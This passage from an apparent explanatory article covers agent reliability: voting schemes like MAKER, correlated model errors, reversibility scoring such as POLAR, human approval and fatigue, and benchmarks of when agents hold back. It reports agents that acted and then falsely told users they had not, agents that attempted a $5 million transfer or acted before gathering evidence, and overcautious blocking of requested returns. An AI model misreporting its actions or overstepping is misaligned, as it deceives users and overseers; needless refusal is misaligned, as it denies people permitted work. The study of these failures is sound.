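This follows from pairing each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with its mirror image, in which every right vote is swapped for a wrong one and vice versa, so the wrong answer wins. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. At p = 0.99, each sample has odds of 99 to 1 of being right, and requiring a lead of 2 raises the odds to 9,801 to 1.

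For a run of s steps that must all be right, the probability of success is the expression above raised to the power s. Solving for k gives the smallest lead that reaches a target success rate t:

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p).

With a million steps, p = 0.99 and a target of 95%, the right-hand side is 3.65, so k has to be 4. A lead of 3 would give a 36% chance of success, and a lead of 4 would give 99%. The next table, also an illustration, shows how long a run each value of k can support at p = 0.99.

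| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong decision | Steps at 95% success | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 50,000 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.9 million | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 490 million | 5.1 |

Raising the required lead k by one makes the feasible run about 99 times as long, so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rule also needs few samples, because on most steps the first k samples agree and the vote ends there. With a lead of 4, it uses about four samples per step, while a fixed-size vote would need nine to match its accuracy.

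The cost stays low only if each vote covers few steps, because a sample with more steps is less likely to be entirely right. With 1,000 steps per sample and 99% accuracy per step, the system would have to draw a very large number of samples before any two matched. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per sample, so MAKER votes on one step at a time.

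### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, whose error rate per step was on the order of 1 in 1,000. From trials on a sample of steps, they calculated that k = 3 would be enough. For each move, the model saw the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next step. The full run contained no errors.

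The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled again. Very long answers usually came from confused, circular reasoning, and the error rate rose to around 10% above about 700 tokens. Such answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but removing them reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. Before the filtering, there were many more of these steps than the one or two expected in the whole run if errors had been independent and equally likely at every step.

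One step took 18 votes, far more than any other. The model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one, which made an illegal move look legal. Two groups of samples proposed the same illegal move but recorded different disk positions afterwards, so the system counted them as different answers. Had it compared only the moves, it would have counted these wrong votes together. The correct answer won, and its lead grew as the researchers drew more samples, but the example shows that a vote can depend heavily on which answers are treated as the same.

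Several features of the puzzle made this result possible. Each step was tiny, and the prompt contained everything the model needed for it. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Any two correct answers matched exactly, whereas two good emails can differ. Each move was only text, so it had no effect on the world before or after the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can execute a long procedure, and the result is impressive by that measure. They leave open whether most office work can be cut into steps this small. In a preliminary test, a version of MAKER that also voted on how to break up a problem multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly, but multiplication, like the puzzle, has exact answers.

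### When the most common answer is wrong

The formula uses a single value of p for every step, but voting doesn't help equally at every step. If a model is always right on 98% of steps and guesses randomly between two answers on the other 2%, its average accuracy is 99%. Voting doesn't improve accuracy on the steps where it guesses, because the majority of several random guesses is still right only half the time.

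Voting does worse at steps where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. A vote converges on the most common answer, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the *modal ceiling* in *When More Sampling Hurts*, after the mode, or most common value. If 60% of samples give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, requiring a lead of 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 picks it less than 2% of the time.

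Steps where the most common answer is wrong can limit the success rate of a long run even if they are extremely rare. If each step has a one in a million chance of being such a step, the chance that a run of a million steps contains none is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Extra votes cannot raise the success rate above that. The earlier calculation gave 99% with k = 4, so even steps this rare remove most of the benefit of voting.

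Researchers usually call this problem *correlated errors*, meaning errors that tend to occur together across samples or models. The phrase can mislead when all the samples come from one model. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between repeated answers to the same problem. The samples behave like independent draws from the model's distribution of answers, but for some problems that distribution favors a wrong answer. More samples can't fix that, but changing the distribution might. For example, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models.

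### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting across different models helps only if they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This agreement was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

A common way to express such a correlation is to convert it into an equivalent number of independent votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

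n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 and were therefore worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Newer and better models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Unlike in the 2025 study, models from different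 companies were about as correlated as models from the same company.

A majority vote among the three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models averaged 71% individually and their majority vote scored 68%, but with only 300 questions, that difference is weak evidence that voting hurt.

Forecasts seem even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make the same error whether or not it happens.

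The correlation between pairs of models is still not enough to predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Hossain and colleagues warn that their figure of 3.5 judges measures how precisely the votes estimate an average, not how accurate the majority is. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the others. In the second, exactly two are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest. The correlation between any two models is zero in both cases, but the majority is wrong on 25% of questions in the first and 75% in the second.

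Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model is wrong at once. No vote among the models' answers can be right in those cases, so voting must fail at least that often. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition math problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model had predicted only 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of language models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and the measured rate would be too high if automatic grading rejected right answers in an unusual form. But even 3% is far too high for a long run in which every step has to be right.

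### A calculation that assumes independence

The importance of correlation is easiest to see in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), which mostly assumes that errors are independent. The paper describes a system from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, and takes its name from a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million. The system breaks a task into small actions, has several models attempt each one, groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group.

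The main calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote of five models is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a majority vote of thirteen is wrong about once in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions for a version that starts with five models and adds more, up to thirteen, when the vote is contested.

Their own formula for correlated errors gives a very different picture. If ρ is the correlation between models and p is the error rate of each, it bounds the error of the vote by

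(1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × p.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. With p = 5%, the bound is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate. They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, apparently because they rearranged the formula incorrectly. Solving it for thirteen models gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

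The system adds models only when a vote looks contested, so it accepts a wrong answer if four of the first five models agree on it. Even with independent errors, at least four of the five models would be wrong on about 30 actions per million. The system could still reach 3.4 errors per million if wrong models rarely gave the same wrong answer, which Patel and colleagues also assume. Under the 3/n rule, confirming that rate by testing would require nearly 900,000 actions without an error.

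Patel and colleagues do say that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share. Their system may well be much more reliable than a single cheap model, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 3.4 per million.

### Voting over whole runs

MAKER votes at every step, before a mistake can spread. A simpler approach is to let an agent finish the task several times and vote on the final answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested this with four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in all.

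Mehta compared taking the majority answer from three runs with giving an answer only if all three agree. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Mehta's figures.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions, one run | Wrong answers per 100 questions, agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
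| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 28 | 17 |

Voting added between 0 and 2 percentage points of accuracy. Requiring agreement added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, though they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. This larger gain comes from skipping questions the agent is likely to get wrong, not from answering any question better. GPT-5 gave about 14 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also about 31 fewer right ones. That can be a very good trade when a wrong answer means an irreversible mistake, but it is a bad one when a wrong answer is only a nuisance.

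Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early mistakes. An agent that searches for the wrong person at its second step spends the rest of the run on that person. If it tends to make the same mistake each time, its runs agree on a wrong answer. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of tasks were consistently wrong, and no test of agreement can catch these errors. Some were scoring faults, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". But on the hardest questions, Mehta judged about 70% of the consistent errors to be real.

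Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by only about one point when all three runs agreed, so agreement is not a general guarantee of accuracy. An operator would have to check whether agreement predicts accuracy for a particular model and task before relying on it.

Whole-run voting also requires tasks that an agent can safely repeat. Mehta's agents only read documents, so repeating their runs was safe. Running a flight-booking agent three times would book three flights, unless two of the runs used a copy of the booking system.

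### Voting only before irreversible actions

Voting at every step takes a lot of compute, and most steps don't need it because the agent can correct a mistaken file search or a bad edit later. An alternative is to vote only when the next action is irreversible. The harness pauses before the action, samples several proposals from the model at the same point in the run, and compares them without executing any. If the proposals agree, it carries out the action once; otherwise it stops.

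Suppose a run has 200 steps, 5 of them irreversible, and each vote uses five samples. Voting at every step takes 1,000 model calls, an increase of 400%. Voting only at the irreversible steps takes 195 + 25 = 220 calls, an increase of 10%.

The protection from voting depends on how the errors arise. In each row of the next table, a single sample at an irreversible step is wrong 1% of the time on average. The middle three columns show the chance that the run carries out at least one wrong irreversible action, assuming that wrong samples at the same step all propose the same action. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

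| How errors arise | No vote | Majority of five | All five must agree | Runs stopped if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate at every step | 4.9% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 22% |
| The same, but all five samples share a tenth of the errors | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Only at one step in 60, where each sample is wrong 60% of the time | 4.9% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 7% |

If errors are independent, a majority vote is clearly better than requiring full agreement, which stops a fifth of all runs for almost no benefit. If errors are concentrated at a few confusing steps, a majority vote is slightly worse than no vote, while requiring full agreement prevents nearly nine out of ten wrong actions. Mehta's results look more like the concentrated case, since majority voting hardly helped and requiring agreement helped a lot. That is a reason to stop when the samples disagree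 about an action that can't be undone, even though many of the stops will be unnecessary.

When the harness stops because the samples disagree, it needs new information, for example from reopening the original record, or a decision from a person. If it instead kept drawing sets of five until one was unanimous, it would carry out the wrong action 88% of the time at the confusing steps in the last row. Comparing the reasons behind the competing proposals may also help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model examine the evidence at the points where several agents' reasoning diverged. This beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average and often recovered a right answer that only a minority had given. The tests used small models on math and knowledge questions, so the benefit for agents'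 actions is uncertain.

Proposals should count as agreeing only if they match on the details that determine the harm. For a payment, these are the recipient, the amount and the account, which a program can compare exactly. The wording of the accompanying message can vary. Grouping proposals by similarity of meaning, as the Six Sigma Agent does, seems risky because two payment instructions that differ by one digit may look almost identical.

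The most serious weakness is probably the shared context. All five samples start from the same record of the run, so if the agent misread an account number at step 12, all five proposals at step 150 may contain the wrong number, and the vote would be unanimous. MAKER largely avoids this by giving each step only the current state, which an earlier vote has already settled. An agent could do something similar by giving some of the samples the user's original request and the source documents instead of its own notes. Rereading the documents would take more compute, but the errors in those samples should be less closely tied to the agent's earlier mistakes.

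The harness also has to identify which actions are irreversible, and it can't rely on the tools to require confirmation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools in the official Model Context Protocol registry have no server-side confirmation step.

Nobody seems to have tested voting only at irreversible steps. The closest experiment is in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, a second model picked one, and the harness executed only that one. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, this raised accuracy by 5% to 10% and made results more consistent between attempts. Using only two proposals brought hardly any gain.

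The experiment shows that a harness can sample and compare actions before executing them in realistic work, without a separate copy of the computer for each proposal. But the second model was always more capable than the first. Kimi-K3, for example, solves about 88% of these tasks alone, compared with 47% for the weaker of the two models that proposed actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, which a vote among equal samples would not provide. Bhandari and colleagues also measured task success, not harm from irreversible actions. *From Uncertainty to Action*, a 2026 study, uses scores of the model's uncertainty at each step to examine whether and when it helps to intervene in an agent's run. These scores don't measure irreversibility, so a mistaken payment would score low if the model was confident about it.

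## Choosing actions with reversibility in mind

A vote among sampled actions uses only what is already in the agent's context. In a long run, more information often arrives later, such as a colleague's reply or a test result. An agent can therefore gain by waiting before an irreversible action, even if the action already looks right.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this problem in 1974, using the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Development is irreversible, while preservation leaves both choices open. If people will know more about the area's value later, developing it now also gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*, or *quasi-option value* in Arrow and Fisher's version.

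Suppose an agent tidying up cloud storage finds an old dataset. Deleting it saves $10 a month, and the agent is looking two months ahead. There is a 10% chance that the owner still needs the data, in which case losing it costs $150. The owner is away and will answer in a month.

| Choice | If not needed (90%) | If needed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +$20 | −$130 | +$5 |
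| Never delete | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait for the answer, then decide | +$10 | $0 | +$9 |

An agent that compares only deleting and keeping will delete the data, because deleting is worth $5 and keeping is worth nothing. But waiting is worth $9. With these costs, leaving out the option to wait leads to the wrong choice whenever the chance that the owner needs the data is between about 7% and 13%.

The result holds even for an agent with no dislike of risk, because the table uses only expected values. But it requires that the owner reply and that the deletion be irreversible. If the owner never replies, the agent faces the same odds a month later with less to gain, so deleting now is the best choice. If a backup allowed someone to restore the data for $20, deleting now would be worth $18 and waiting would waste money.

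### Learning which actions to avoid

Irreversible actions are a practical problem in reinforcement learning. A robot learns by attempting a task many times, and if it knocks an object off the table, someone has to put the object back before the next attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) reduced the number of manual resets by training two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that returns everything to the starting position.

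While it trains, the reset policy also learns to estimate how well a reset would go after any action. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset will work. The system checks it before every forward action. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target with half as many manual resets as standard training required. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and performed better in the end, perhaps because it spent less time at the bottom. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

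Eysenbach and colleagues point out two limitations of their system. It can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, which is fine in a simulator but not for an agent with access to a company's only customer database. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

The method also does badly when recovery is impossible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses simulated tasks in which recovery can be made gradually harder. In one, an agent has to get past a trap that pulls it in more strongly than it can push back. As the trap grew, agents using Leave No Trace and similar methods got stuck more often, until nearly every run ended in the trap. When the trap was the same size but weak enough to escape, no run ended there.

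An agent won't necessarily get trapped, though, because the risk can fall as it learns. MoReFree, a method that plans using a learned model of its surroundings, got caught in a trap while exploring but eventually found a fast route across it and then avoided getting caught every time.

The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) requests a manual reset when a classifier labels its current state irreversible. This is useful when a person can reverse the mistake, for example by putting a block back on a table, but the request comes too late if the agent has done something a person can't undo, such as sending an email.

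### Penalizing lost possibilities

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to keep agents from causing unnecessary damage without listing everything they must not break. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but banning all irreversible actions would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. They instead subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

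The obvious penalty is a fixed amount for making the earlier state unreachable. But this charges the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to break something has no reason to limit the damage. *Relative reachability* instead looks at all the states the agent could otherwise have reached:

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0).

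In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If the agent could have reached 8 of 10 states from the baseline but can no longer reach 3 of those 8, the penalty is 3/10, or 0.3.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In one case, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent hadn't acted.

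Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. This baseline can still fail. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, which does less damage than a crash.

The more basic obstacle is that the exact calculation requires knowing whether the agent can get from every state to every other state, which is feasible only in tiny grid worlds. The calculation also gives all states equal weight, although people care much more about some than others. A language-model agent in an office would need a way to decide which states are worth keeping reachable, and the formula doesn't provide one.

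### Learning from the order of events

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues found an easier way to detect irreversible actions. They take two observations from the same run, shuffle them and train a classifier to predict which came first. If a glass is whole in one observation and broken in the other, the order is clear because broken glasses don't mend. If a door is open in one and closed in the other, the classifier can only guess. When two observations always occur in the same order, there is probably an irreversible action between them.

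The method needs no labels or knowledge of the task. An agent can use the reversibility estimate while exploring, by receiving a penalty for actions that look irreversible, or while working, by rejecting any action whose estimate is too low. The researchers tested it on problems including Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out.

However, events can consistently occur in the same order for reasons other than irreversibility. If an agent has only ever driven from home to work, the classifier will label the trip irreversible. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how varied the agent's past behavior is. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies two more practical problems. The classifier compares events within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a reversal that takes longer. Also, a single threshold for rejecting actions rarely suits every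 part of a complicated environment.

Shaik and Venkataraman also object that once an object has fallen out of the robot's reach, each observation looks the same as the one before, so the classifier can't distinguish this from an object resting harmlessly on the table. The objection is right about states but weaker about actions. The classifier could still learn that the push over the edge only ever happens in one direction, and an agent needs to recognize that push to avoid the fall.

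All three methods learn from many attempts in the same environment, usually including some disasters. A language-model agent often has to judge an action it has never taken, in a system it has never seen, and it may get only one attempt.

### POLAR: scoring an action before it runs

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces this experience with a list that a person writes in advance. The list records how each tool's effects can be reversed, if at all. When an agent proposes a change, the program looks for a sequence of later actions that would undo it and gives each one a score from 0 to 1.

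| How the effect can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool undoes it exactly | The list writer's confidence in the entry |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | The same confidence if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It reaches someone or something outside the system | 0 |

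For example, a step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence.

Using the weakest step guarantees that one impossible reversal blocks the action. But the score doesn't fall as the recovery gets longer. If each step of a recovery had a 90% chance of working, ten such steps would all work only 35% of the time, while the weakest-step score would still be 0.9. (POLAR's scores are not probabilities, and it doesn't test whether a recovery would work.)

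Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. POLAR raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Results were worse for the shop, where the reward of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because POLAR kept blocking returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

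The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, the researchers removed so many entries from the list that POLAR blocked nearly every change. This version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing can score well on such tests because the right outcome of some tasks is to change nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent that gives only empty responses scores 38% on tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark POLAR used.

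POLAR blocked 1,745 actions. Nobody labeled them as harmful or harmless, so its false alarm rate and the number of harmful actions it prevented are unknown. The experiment does show that reversibility alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to block an action. A permanent refund is fine if the customer wants it and the rules allow it, while changing the wrong account is a mistake even if the change can be undone.

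### Planning moves that need no score

An agent can get much of the benefit of option value by doing things in a sensible order. In one *AgentAbstain* scenario (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Several leading models cancelled the flight first and then found that they couldn't make the new booking, which left the user with no flight. Looking up the available seats first would have taken one harmless query.

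Putting the irreversible step last helps even when the agent doesn't know what might go wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each has a 1% chance of revealing a problem that stops the run. The agent finishes 82% of the time regardless of the order of the steps. But if the only irreversible step comes first, about 17% of runs end with that step done and the task unfinished, compared with none if it comes last.

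The safer order can have a downside. For example, booking a new flight before cancelling the old one protects the traveler from being left without a flight but may mean paying for both. When a task has several irreversible steps that don't depend on each other, it makes sense to start with the one most likely to fail, because if it fails, the agent won't have taken the others yet.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it, for instance by listing the files that a deletion would remove. It is most useful for catching a common mistake, where the command is right but its target is too broad. The list can go out of date if someone adds a file before the real run.

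An agent that works on a copy can carry out the whole task and compare the result with the original before anyone replaces it. Actions on the copy must not affect anything outside it. For example, a copied customer database still holds real email addresses, so an agent that tests a mailing on it may email real customers. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no useful copy. The agent can revise the draft many times, but it eventually has to send it to the real recipient.

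### When to ask a person

Asking a person is another way to get information before an irreversible choice. It is worthwhile if

e × L × c > k,

where e is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, c is the chance that the person catches the error, and k is the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent is about to pay a new supplier $2,000. Based on past records, 2% of such payments are wrong, and the company can't recover money sent in error. Asking for approval costs $5 in time and delay, and the approver catches 70% of errors. Asking saves 0.02 × $2,000 × 0.7 = $28 on average, more than the $5 cost, so the agent should ask. For a $200 payment, asking saves only $2.80, so the agent should pay without asking.

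L should include only the part of the loss that nobody can recover, the cost of recovering the rest, and any harm beyond the money itself. If the supplier were a long-standing partner who would return a mistaken payment, L might be $50 of staff time, and asking would save 70 cents.

The rule ignores the cost of people sometimes rejecting actions that were right. If the approver wrongly rejects 1% of good payments and each wrong rejection costs $100, asking for approval costs about another dollar per payment. That hardly matters here, but it would for an action that is almost always right and urgently needed.

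The error rate e is the hardest number to estimate. An agent's own confidence is a doubtful source, because an agent that has misread an invoice may still be sure it read it correctly. Error rates from past actions of the same kind are a better source. Sampling several proposals for the same action can also help, since disagreement among them can show that a particular case is riskier than usual.

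### Approval fatigue

The value of asking also depends on c, which tends to fall as the number of requests grows. In the example, asking isn't worthwhile if the approver catches fewer than 12.5% of errors. An approver who clicks "approve" without reading would catch none, but the record would still show that a person had checked every payment.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Not all of this was carelessness, since many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But people stop reading alerts when they keep getting irrelevant ones.

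The evidence on AI agents is more mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for code edits, which are easy to reverse, but not for a payment that goes through in half a second, before anyone can step in.

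One remedy is for the agent to ask less often, for instance only before irreversible actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose pausing an agent only when a specific condition for the next action is missing, and matching the response to that condition. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm something it relies on, it runs one check and hands the task to a person if the check fails. It asks for approval only if the action is a serious commitment that the user hasn't explicitly authorized.

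In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven families of models, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorized scenarios usable. Most real actions are not hazardous, so false alarms could far outnumber useful stops. If 1% of 10,000 actions were hazardous and the same rates held, the system would stop about 90 of them, along with roughly 800 to 2,500 actions that were fine. People would see 9 to 28 needless pauses for every useful one, which may well be enough to cause the fatigue the design is meant to prevent.

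### Do agents hold back?

Needless pauses would matter less if agents could tell when to stop. Liu and colleagues tested this ability in July 2026 with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. Each pair has one version of a task where the agent should go ahead and another with a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

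The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back correctly in 59.1% of those where they shouldn't. They were fairly good at noticing that they lacked a tool, but much worse at noticing conflicting evidence. When the warning appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

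In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, their failure was harmless because they took no critical action, but they didn't explain that something was wrong. In 2.6%, they acted and then told the user that they had not. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied what agents check before they act, using newer models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, published in October 2026, has 656 cases. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and is eligible for a refund, and confirm its amount. A program checks the record of the run to determine whether the agent established each fact before acting.

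When the researchers described an action and asked whether to allow it, block it or wait, most of the ten combinations of model and harness were right more than 90% of the time. When the agents had to investigate and carry out a single action, they succeeded in only 31% to 61% of cases. In 37% to 67% of the runs where an agent attempted an action, it acted before it had all the evidence. When the right decision was to do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the required investigation 22% to 63% of the time. Once an agent had all the evidence, it nearly always acted correctly.

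This standard is strict because an agent that refunds the right charge without checking still fails the case. The figures therefore measure how often agents rely on luck or assumption, and they overstate how often harm would result.

A further experiment suggests that the agents' assumptions can do harm. In 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, and three agents still acted in about half of the runs. Oddly, they acted less often when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, acted in 6 cases instead of 23. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record or looked suspicious.

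Too much restraint can also be harmful, because the agent refuses tasks it should do. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in Liu and colleagues' test but made different mixes of errors. Gemini failed 9.5% of the tasks it should have done and 34.6% of those it should have declined, while Claude failed 23.5% and 21.0%. Suppose the agent should decline one request in 100, and treat every failure to decline as a wrong action, which overstates the harm. Claude is then the better choice only if a wrong action is more than about 100 times as harmful as a needlessly failed task. If the agent should decline one request in ten, that threshold drops to about 9 times.

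Many irreversible actions easily exceed such a ratio, while a mistaken search or a bad draft falls far below it. The ideal agent would therefore be cautious about actions with lasting effects and quick about everything else. The models in the test made almost no such distinction, declining in 63.0% of the tasks that involved changing something and in 62.0% of those that only asked for information.

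## Undoing actions after they go wrong

Some wrong actions will get past every vote, check and approval, and how much damage they do depends on what the surrounding system can repair. Engineers who build databases and distributed systems have long dealt with programs that stop halfway through a job and networks that lose messages. Agent developers have borrowed three of their tools: snapshots, sagas and idempotency keys.

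### Snapshots and rollback

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state, and a *rollback* restores it. A harness can take a snapshot of a coding agent's project folder before every action, and can limit the storage needed by saving only the files that changed. A rollback can then restore a folder the agent deleted, even if nobody remembers what was in it, and nobody has to work out in advance how to reverse each kind of action.

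Rollback suits reversible actions whose effects are all inside the snapshot. A copy of a project folder doesn't include a customer's inbox or a bank's records. Rollback also removes every change made after the snapshot, including other people's work, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment with a shared text file.

### Sagas

Databases can also group several changes into a *transaction*, so that either all take effect or none do. To guarantee this, a database often locks the records involved until the transaction ends. That works for a bank transfer that takes milliseconds, but an airline won't lock its seats for two hours while an agent looks for a hotel.

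In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long jobs. A saga splits a job into steps T1, T2, T3 and so on, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating action C1, C2, C3 and so on. If T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1, in that order, because later steps can depend on earlier ones.

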